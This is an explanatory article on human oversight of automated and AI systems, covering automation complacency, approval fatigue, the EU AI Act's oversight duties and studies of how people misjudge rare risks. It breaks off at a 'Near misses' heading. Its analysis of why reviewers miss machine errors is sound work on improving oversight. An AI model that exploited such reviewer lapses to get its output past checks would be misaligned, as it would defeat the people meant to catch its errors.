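# Human oversight of AI systems, operator complacency, and the gap between perceived and statistical risk

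## What is a human in the loop expected to do?

A human in the loop watches an automated system, or approves its output, to stop its errors before they cause harm. Aviation and chemical plants have long used this arrangement, called human oversight, and it now extends to cars, hospitals, welfare offices and software that writes code.

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has almost nothing to correct on an ordinary trip, but is expected to step in when the system fails. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode, which steers and brakes while the driver keeps watch, failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as an example of a system running in conditions it could not interpret.

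That driver was a backup operator, a person who monitors a machine while it does the task and must take over when it fails. A reviewer instead accepts or rejects a machine's outputs or proposed actions one at a time. A radiologist who reads a mammogram alongside an AI system's rating is a reviewer, and so is a programmer who approves each command a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) proposes to run.

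To stop an error, a backup operator or a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to overrule the machine, and act in time. Someone with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the previous steps, stops only about two errors in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Depending on the physical situation, the backup operator may have only a few seconds to do all this, and may get no warning that action is needed. The reviewer gets a prompt with every case. Each case can usually wait, so the pressure on her comes from the number of other cases waiting for review.

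A partially automated car, such as the Tesla, steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise it throughout. A driverless car drives within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, with no human driver on board. Companies have also tested driverless prototypes with a backup operator in the driving seat, and a crash in one is evidence about the supervision as well as the machine.

### Errors made, errors caught

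The failure rate is the share of a machine's outputs or operating time in which it errs. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the overseer detects and stops. In a hypothetical benefits office, software decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, a failure rate of 1%. A reviewer who catches 70 of those errors has a catch rate of 70% and lets 30 through. If she also overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 errors, and the office ends up with 129 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the software alone.

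Now suppose a better version of the software gets only 10 claims wrong, and the reviewer, who seldom sees an error any more, catches 4 of them. Her catch rate has dropped from 70% to 40%, but only 6 errors get past her instead of 30. One reason organisations overlook this decline in checking is that results can still improve.

Automation complacency is checking a machine less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. For example, a driver may start reading messages at the wheel after her car's automation has handled a hundred commutes without incident. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses the standard names for these two forms of bias, commission errors and omission errors. A doctor makes a commission error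 when she prescribes a drug the software recommends even though the chart in front of her lists an allergy to it. A pharmacist makes an omission error when he lets a dangerous combination of drugs through because no alert appeared.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch. A guard monitoring security screens, for example, misses more in the second hour than in the first few minutes. Approval fatigue is the tendency to review requests less carefully as they accumulate. A programmer might read an agent's first ten commands but approve the fiftieth without reading it. These lapses can look alike to an observer, though their remedies may differ. A break may restore the guard's attention, but it won't give a driver who trusts her car's automation too much any new reason to doubt it.

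Her doubt, or lack of it, reflects perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever the records show. Statistical risk is the frequency of a harm per unit of exposure, such as deaths per hundred million miles, and analysts estimate it from records. Personal experience is a poor guide to statistical risk when failures are rare. A driver has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous mistakes in 100 trips if her car makes one on 1 trip in 1,000, and about a 99% chance if it makes one on 1 trip in 10,000. She therefore learns very little from 100 clean trips about which car she owns, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Comparing a machine with a human benchmark, the rate at which humans crash or make errors, also requires records.

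### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the overseer's job is so hard to do well, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In her account, a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In many plants, that includes handling abnormal conditions. Automating the easy parts of the work also makes the hard parts harder.

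Taking over from the automation becomes harder because the operator's skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching the automatic controls, a former expert may perform like a novice when taking over, when something has already gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

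The operator who takes over also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has to act on much less information.

People are bad at monitoring, which fills the rest of the shift. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that people can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. The automatic controls may also hide a fault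 by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Bainbridge argued that if a plant installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. It is weaker where checking is easier, as when a reviewer can test a program in a minute or glance at a photograph that software has labelled.

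Bainbridge suggested keeping operators and giving them a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also thought that the systems that need intervention least often may need the greatest investment in operator training.

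### The duty in European law

The EU has made oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems. Its AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, generally the company that develops the system, must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

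- understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, requires an extra check by at least two competent people, who must separately confirm a match before the deployer (the organisation using the system) acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Adding a person does not take a system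 out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and that oversight is a condition of compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation that lawyers call the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products.

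Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require anyone to measure one. It relies on awareness to counter automation bias. This is a weak remedy, since a driver can know that attention drifts and still lose focus. Technical standards may add detail. As of May 2026, the European standards bodies had released three drafts for public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and were still preparing most of the others, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

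### Flawed assumptions about overseers

The EDPS briefing, published in September 2025, lists twelve assumptions about oversight that the authority considers flawed. Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. People who design backup roles are especially tempted to make the second assumption, which fails when the system cannot recognise that a case is unusual.

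Seven more assumptions concern how people and machines work together. Organisations assume that a recommendation does not influence human judgement, and that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. Organisations also assume that overseers have the authority to disagree and a practical way to do so. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

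The EDPS also disputes that a human and a machine together work better than either alone, that oversight can make up for a defective system, and that explaining a system's output improves oversight. A simple, plausible explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

The last three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments, shows how the assumption about intentions can fail. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

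The EDPS chose its cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. But they show that inattention is only part of the problem. For example, a better alarm would not help a Polish adviser who notices a mistake but is not allowed to correct it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green sees the oversight requirement itself as part of the problem. He collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms and sorted them by what they prescribe. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and does not depend on it. Green put the European Commission's original proposal for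 the AI Act in this group.

Green argues that the rules on solely automated decisions are easy to escape, because adding a nominal reviewer is enough. They also miss many of the most disputed systems, in courts and child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision. Relying on human discretion is difficult for a different reason. The research Green reviews finds that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they discount accurate recommendations, follow inaccurate ones and often override in the wrong places. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

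His second charge, a political one, is that a promise of human review gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting a faulty algorithm and lets them and their vendors shift the blame for its harms onto low-level staff.

Green would keep algorithms under human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency would also have to win public approval before using the algorithm. The EDPS puts more hope in giving overseers enough time, training and authority to intervene. Those measures could help overseers catch a larger share of errors, but under Green's rule the agency would have to show that they do before using the system.

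## Why do people fear some dangers more than the death counts warrant?

Perceived risk differs from statistical risk in fairly predictable ways. Psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, began measuring the difference in the 1970s, and much of the later work extends or disputes their studies.

### Judged and actual deaths

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's beliefs about 41 causes of death with the records. The causes included smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, and heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. The researchers showed 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose local members they considered among the town's best-informed citizens. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely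 to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was.

The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose it, and on average they thought accidents were 25 times as deadly. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

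A wrong choice between two causes doesn't show which one a person misjudged, so the team asked another 74 students to estimate absolute numbers of deaths. The team told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives the geometric mean of the motor vehicle group's estimates, a type of average that a few huge guesses can't dominate.

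| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

These students overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. The electrocution group gave lower numbers for most causes, presumably because they started from a smaller figure, but their errors followed much the same pattern.

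Students also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were about as common. Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through the estimates to show what students typically guessed for a cause of a given frequency. The estimate for homicide was less than half the true number but twice the number on the curve, while the estimate for diabetes was a third of the number on the curve. Homicide therefore appears on published lists of "overestimated" causes, although the students underestimated it. Estimates were also above the curve for tornadoes, floods, pregnancy and accidents, and below it for stroke, asthma, tuberculosis and lightning.

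People were often confident in these judgements. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which participants stated the odds that they had picked the more common of two causes of death. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues also told participants about the likely sources of bias, but they still could not correct for them.

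### What comes to mind

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall. But murders are easier to recall than deaths from diabetes for reasons unrelated to how often they happen.

News coverage is one reason. Over 184 days, the Eugene newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide nationally. *Facts vs. Fears* reports a similar slant in a newspaper in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents, but the two newspapers together ran about three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Even after adjusting for the actual number of deaths, the researchers found correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between the deaths each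 newspaper reported and the deaths people estimated.

Even a correlation this strong could reflect influence in the other direction, since editors choose stories they expect readers to care about. More recent tests have found only limited support for the idea that distorted coverage distorts people's judgement in the same way. People may consider where they learned of a case, and give a friend's heart attack more weight than a murder on the evening news.

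An experiment with cars gives cleaner evidence for availability, because the researchers controlled what participants saw. Students looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated what share of failures each one caused. The full diagram had six named categories, such as battery and fuel trouble, and a seventh for all other problems. Students who saw it put 8% of failures under "other". A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition or mischief. The first group had attributed 47% of failures to those three categories and "other" combined, so the second group should have put about 47% under "other", but they put only 14%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were not much better. Those with the shortened diagram put 22% under "other" when the figure should have been 44%.

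Slovic and colleagues concluded that people did not think of what they could not see. Availability can therefore make people fear a danger too little as well as too much. When an engineer lists ways a machine could fail, the list may make other failures harder to think of.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

Counting deaths is only one way to think about danger. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Three were groups of lay people: students, League of Women Voters members and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The fourth was a group of experts on risk. Participants ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky got 200.

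The groups agreed on a good deal. All the lay groups thought motorcycles and handguns were very risky and home appliances fairly safe. But the experts ranked some technologies very differently from the public, as this selection shows (1 is the riskiest of the 30).

| Hazard | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
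| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The researchers then collected the best estimates of annual deaths they could find, which covered 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, while the correlation for the lay groups was between 0.50 and 0.62. Ignorance of the death tolls explains only part of this difference. League members and students gave nuclear power the highest risk rating, even though they estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

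Participants were worried about how deadly a disastrous year could be. When they estimated how many times deadlier such a year would be than an average one, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident, with about a 1 in 2 million chance of one that bad in a given year across 100 reactors. Independent reviewers later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, though they could not tell by how much.

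Disasters could not explain the ratings of most other items, because few of them can kill thousands of people at once. So all four groups also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics:

- whether people face the risk voluntarily;
- whether death comes immediately or later;
- how well the people exposed understand the risk;
- how well science understands it;
- how far people can control it;
- whether it is new or familiar;
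- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread;
- how likely an accident is to be fatal.

Participants rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of almost every scale. They saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. Four factors together predicted the average risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly: estimated deaths in a normal year, the multiplier for a disastrous year, dread, and the likelihood that an accident would be fatal. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' ratings.

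Many of the scales overlap. Risks that people choose, for example, also tend to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings, and found two. Dread risk reflects how much a hazard frightens people, and hazards that score high on it tend to seem catastrophic, deadly and hard to control. Unknown risk reflects how poorly people think a hazard is understood, and it is higher for new technologies and delayed harms. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread matters more, and that the higher a hazard scores on it, the riskier lay people consider it and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Driverless cars share some of these features, since they are new and give passengers little control.

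### Feelings and probabilities

Dread is also part of a second explanation, the affect heuristic, in which people judge a danger partly by how they feel about it. Someone who dislikes a technology tends to see it as both risky and useless, although risky technologies often survive because they are useful. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this by giving students short texts about technologies such as nuclear power, some describing only the benefits and others only the risks. Students who read that the benefits were high often lowered their rating of the risk, which the text had not mentioned. If they had judged risks and benefits separately on the evidence, a text about benefits should not have changed their view of the risk.

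A third explanation, probability neglect, is that strong feelings make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The typical answer rose from $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For other participants, who imagined a painful electric shock instead, it rose only from $7 to $10.

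"Neglect" slightly overstates this result, since people did pay more to avoid the more likely shock. The payments were also hypothetical. But the comparison with money shows that the participants could take account of probability when the outcome did not frighten them. A frightened person may therefore get little comfort from learning that a disaster is very unlikely, especially if the explanation describes the disaster in detail. *Facts vs. Fears* gives the example of an engineer who defends a nuclear waste store by listing all the improbable ways it could leak. The audience may leave thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised.

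### Road deaths after September 2001

Avoiding one danger can expose people to another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and some of them drove instead. Driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying on a commercial airline, so the switch probably caused additional deaths.

In a 2004 study, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal US crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died on the roads than expected, which was more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes hijacked on September 11. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and put the extra deaths at about 1,500.

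Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon published a higher estimate in 2009, after adjusting for time trends, weather and road conditions. They attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for that period, and as many as 2,300 in total as the effect faded. The estimates differ so much because each depends on a guess about how many people would have died without the attacks. The country had over 40,000 road deaths a year, so a small change in that guess greatly changes the estimate.

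The studies also assume that the extra deaths came from people choosing to drive. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed this in 2009. They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near most of the attacks, where citations related to alcohol and drugs also increased. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse, which could explain the deaths without a nationwide move from planes to cars. Some people who did switch may have wanted to avoid the new delays at airport security. Fear of flying probably caused some deaths, because people did fly less and driving is more dangerous, but the number is much less certain than the best-known figures suggest.

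### Are the judgements wrong?

Ordinary uncertainty, without fear or vivid memories, may explain part of the pattern in the 1978 study. Suppose a student has no idea whether botulism kills 2 people a year or 2,000. A guess in the middle is reasonable, but it will be far too high if the answer is 2. No guess could be too low by more than 2, because the number of deaths can't be negative. For the most common causes, uncertainty pulls guesses down instead. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because imperfect estimates are usually less extreme than the quantities they estimate.

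Another experiment by Lichtenstein and colleagues fits this explanation, because people with better information need to guess less. When students compared how often words appear in English, which they had experienced all their lives, they did not underestimate large differences the way they had with causes of death.

But regression explains only why the curve is flattened. It should leave the causes in roughly the right order, but the estimates for floods were higher than those for asthma, which killed nine times as many people. Random mistakes can't explain this, because the two groups of students started from different figures and still erred in the same direction on the same causes. The correlation between their departures from the curve was 0.91. Something the students shared, such as what they had heard or found memorable, must have shaped those errors.

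The measured size of an error also depends on how the question is asked. *Facts vs. Fears* summarises an experiment in which one group estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die. Their average answer was 393. A second group was told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their answers implied about 6 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 1, so both groups overestimated the danger, but the first group did so by much more.

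#### Experts as the standard

*Rating the Risks* and the studies that followed it encouraged the view, on thin evidence, that experts see risks accurately while the public does not. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that had compared the accuracy of the two groups, and it relied on a mixed set of 15 experts. They tested insurance underwriters and university students, found that both groups ranked potentially lethal events quite well, and questioned the assumption that expert risk assessors are better at judging the size of a risk.

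*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) had already reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with judgements of risk, so expertise might not have caused the differences in judgement. Experts may still be more accurate, and the underwriters' own field may not have given them much of an advantage on this task. But without good evidence that experts are more accurate, their ratings are a poor substitute for actual records when checking whether lay people are wrong.

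Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it.

#### How much do dread and unfamiliarity explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticised the claim that a few characteristics account for perceived risk. The near-perfect predictions in *Rating the Risks* concern group averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. The study's correlation of 0.95 for League members and students means that the predictors account for about 90% of the variation in average ratings across hazards. Sjöberg argued that the standard characteristics explain only about 20% of the variation in individual ratings. He thought they left out important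 beliefs, such as the sense that a technology interferes with nature.

Despite his criticism, the two factors are still useful for predicting which technologies will alarm the public, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular person will be alarmed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had themselves asked how far results from group averages apply to individuals.

Other researchers have found the same two factors in different groups and with larger sets of hazards, and several studies add a third, the number of people exposed. But the method affects the result, because participants rate characteristics the researcher has chosen. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were. Participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard characteristics were quite different. After reviewing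 such results, Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is no single way to map how people see risk.

#### What the death counts leave out

Slovic and his colleagues argued that lay people judge risk by more than annual deaths. They also consider whether an accident could be catastrophic, whether the people exposed agreed to the risk, whether those who bear the danger also get the benefits, and how future generations might be affected. Slovic and his colleagues therefore did not regard every difference between public judgments and the statistics as a mistake. If two technologies each kill 100 people a year, it is not irrational to object more to the one whose victims never accepted the risk. The public also had reasons to doubt official reassurances, because experts had once irradiated children's enlarged tonsils and allowed people to watch atomic bomb tests at close range.

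An accident can also matter because of what people learn from it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that the public treated it as a sign of future trouble. This can be sensible when a technology is new and there is little data on it, since one unexpected failure may show that the official risk estimate was wrong.

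The defence can justify strict regulation of a technology that kills few people in a normal year. It cannot excuse an estimate of 10,668 deaths from stroke when the actual number was 209,100, because the students were asked only for the number of deaths. *Rating the Risks* is an intermediate case. Its instructions referred to deaths, for example by including pedestrians and cyclists among motor vehicle fatalities, so the lay groups may have brought in considerations that the researchers had not asked about.

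The defence also doesn't help a traveller who drives 1,000 miles instead of flying because she wants to arrive alive, since driving is more likely to kill her. Similarly, if a human in the loop is supposed to prevent as many injuries as possible but watches most closely for the failures that frighten her, she may have little attention left for the ones that cause most of the harm.

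## Why do people guard less against dangers they know well?

People who have faced a danger hundreds of times without harm tend to take fewer precautions against it. In the 1970s, most motorists knew that seat belts prevented deaths and injuries, but few wore them, even after many advertising campaigns. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) that drivers were learning from experience not to wear seat belts.

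### One trip and 40,000 trips

They estimated that a car trip in the United States carried about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury, meaning one that lasted beyond the day of the accident. Drivers who didn't wear a seat belt therefore saved a little effort on each trip and almost always arrived safely, so wearing one almost never brought a visible benefit.

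The risk looks different over a lifetime. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. To find the chance of at least one accident, multiply the chance of avoiding it on one trip by itself 40,000 times and subtract the result from 1:

- fatal accident: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.01
- disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

The average driver had about a 1% chance of dying in a car and a one in three chance of a disabling injury. The calculation treats every trip as equally dangerous and independent of the others, so it overstates the risk for careful drivers and understates it for reckless ones. Seat belts would also have prevented only some of these deaths and injuries.

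Reckless drivers are unlikely to make that correction themselves. In surveys from several countries, 75% to 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985) that people who speed and follow too closely still make trip after trip without mishap, which they take as proof of their skill, and that the accidents they hear about happen to others.

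People may also ignore a danger once its probability seems low enough. In a laboratory game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players ran a farm and decided whether to insure it against five natural hazards. The most likely hazard had a 25% chance of happening and would cost $1,980. The rarest had a 0.2% chance and would cost $247,500, enough to lose the farm. Every policy cost $500, slightly more than the $495 expected loss from each hazard (its probability multiplied by its cost). 73% of players insured against the most likely hazard and only 33% against the rarest, although standard economic theory predicts that people will be most eager to insure against ruin.

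This neglect is partly reasonable, because nobody can worry about every lift that might fall or dam that might burst. The researchers thought a driver considering one trip and an official considering all the country's trips could both be right about what they saw.

They also tested whether drivers could adopt the longer view. They gave 79 people, mostly students, the odds of death and injury for either a single trip or 40,000 trips. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, while 10% of the single-trip group expected to change their habits. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the other. But the lifetime group also read that belts were "quite important", and the single-trip group read that they were "just not necessary", so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the odds themselves. The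 experiment also measured only intentions, which the researchers warned might weaken after more safe trips.

Safe experience also helps explain why the same public feared nuclear power. People drove every day, but had no first-hand experience of a reactor running safely to weigh against what they read in the news.

### Description and experience

Psychologists have since directly compared these two ways of learning about a risk. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), give the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen one have a seizure.

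The researchers asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles, played for points worth two cents each. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed a random outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for money. The table shows how many students chose the option with a rare outcome.

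| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chosen from description | Chosen from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
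| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

In the first two rows the rare outcome is bad, and the students who learned by clicking were much more willing to risk it. In the other four it is good, and they were less willing to try for it. All six differences are in the direction we would expect if experience made rare outcomes count for less, although the difference in the third row is small enough to be due to chance. Researchers call this the description-experience gap. The second row is closest to an overseer's situation, because skipping a check saves a little effort nearly every time but occasionally leads to a large loss.

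In these choices, the students who read the odds behaved as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. But descriptions do not always make people take rare events seriously, as the uninsured farmers show.

### Why small samples mislead

The clicking students made a median of only 15 clicks per problem, or about seven on each button. In the fifth gamble in the table, 18 of the 25 students never saw the win of 32.

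Small samples also mislead people who do see the rare event. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome. They should see it twice on average. About 285 people see it exactly twice, 323 see it more often and 392 see it less often, so more people underestimate its chance than overestimate it. The average is still correct because some people see it far too often. The imbalance was much greater in the experiment, where 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

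The students' choices reflected the outcomes they had seen. In the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the risk, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

Recent draws also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues predicted each student's choice correctly 75% of the time from the average payoff in the second half of that student's draws, compared with 59% from the first half. People usually haven't seen a rare event recently, so giving recent draws more weight would reduce the event's influence even in a large sample.

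#### How much is sampling error?

In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed the data, ran a replication, and concluded that sampling error, rather than psychology, explained almost all of the apparent reversal. A student who clicks seven times and sees only zeros has no reason to think a loss of 32 exists, so she isn't underweighting it. Barron and Ursino (2013) argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

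The best test is whether the gap disappears when people see rare outcomes as often as their true probabilities imply. In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices from studies in which people sampled before choosing. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error was close to zero. Fox and Hadar were therefore right about the main cause, though they were probably wrong to attribute nearly all of the gap to it.

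The dispute matters less for an overseer than for theories of choice. She cannot keep sampling until her sample is representative, because she sees only what the machine happens to do on her shift. Telling her the failure rate may not be enough to keep her on guard either. In experiments on repeated choice, people were told they could accept a sure loss of 1 or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the sure loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

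### What 500 cases can tell a reviewer

If a machine fails once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checks 500 cases has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no failures. Among 100 such reviewers, about 61 would see no failures, 30 would see one, and 9 would see two or more. None of them could work out the true rate from their own record. Most would estimate that the machine never fails, and the 30 who saw one failure would estimate 1 in 500, twice the true rate.

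A reviewer needs to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure from the machine that fails once in 1,000. If their employer pooled the records of all 100 reviewers, it would have 50,000 cases and about 50 failures, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the failure rate.

That assumes the reviewers notice the failures. A failure that a reviewer misses looks to her like a success, unless someone tells her about the harm. If she catches 70% of failures, her chance of noticing none in 500 cases rises from 61% to 70%, and if she catches only 40%, it rises to 82%. The less carefully she checks, the more reliable the machine appears, which gives her a reason to check even less. Automation complacency can therefore sustain itself even if the machine doesn't change.

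### Near misses

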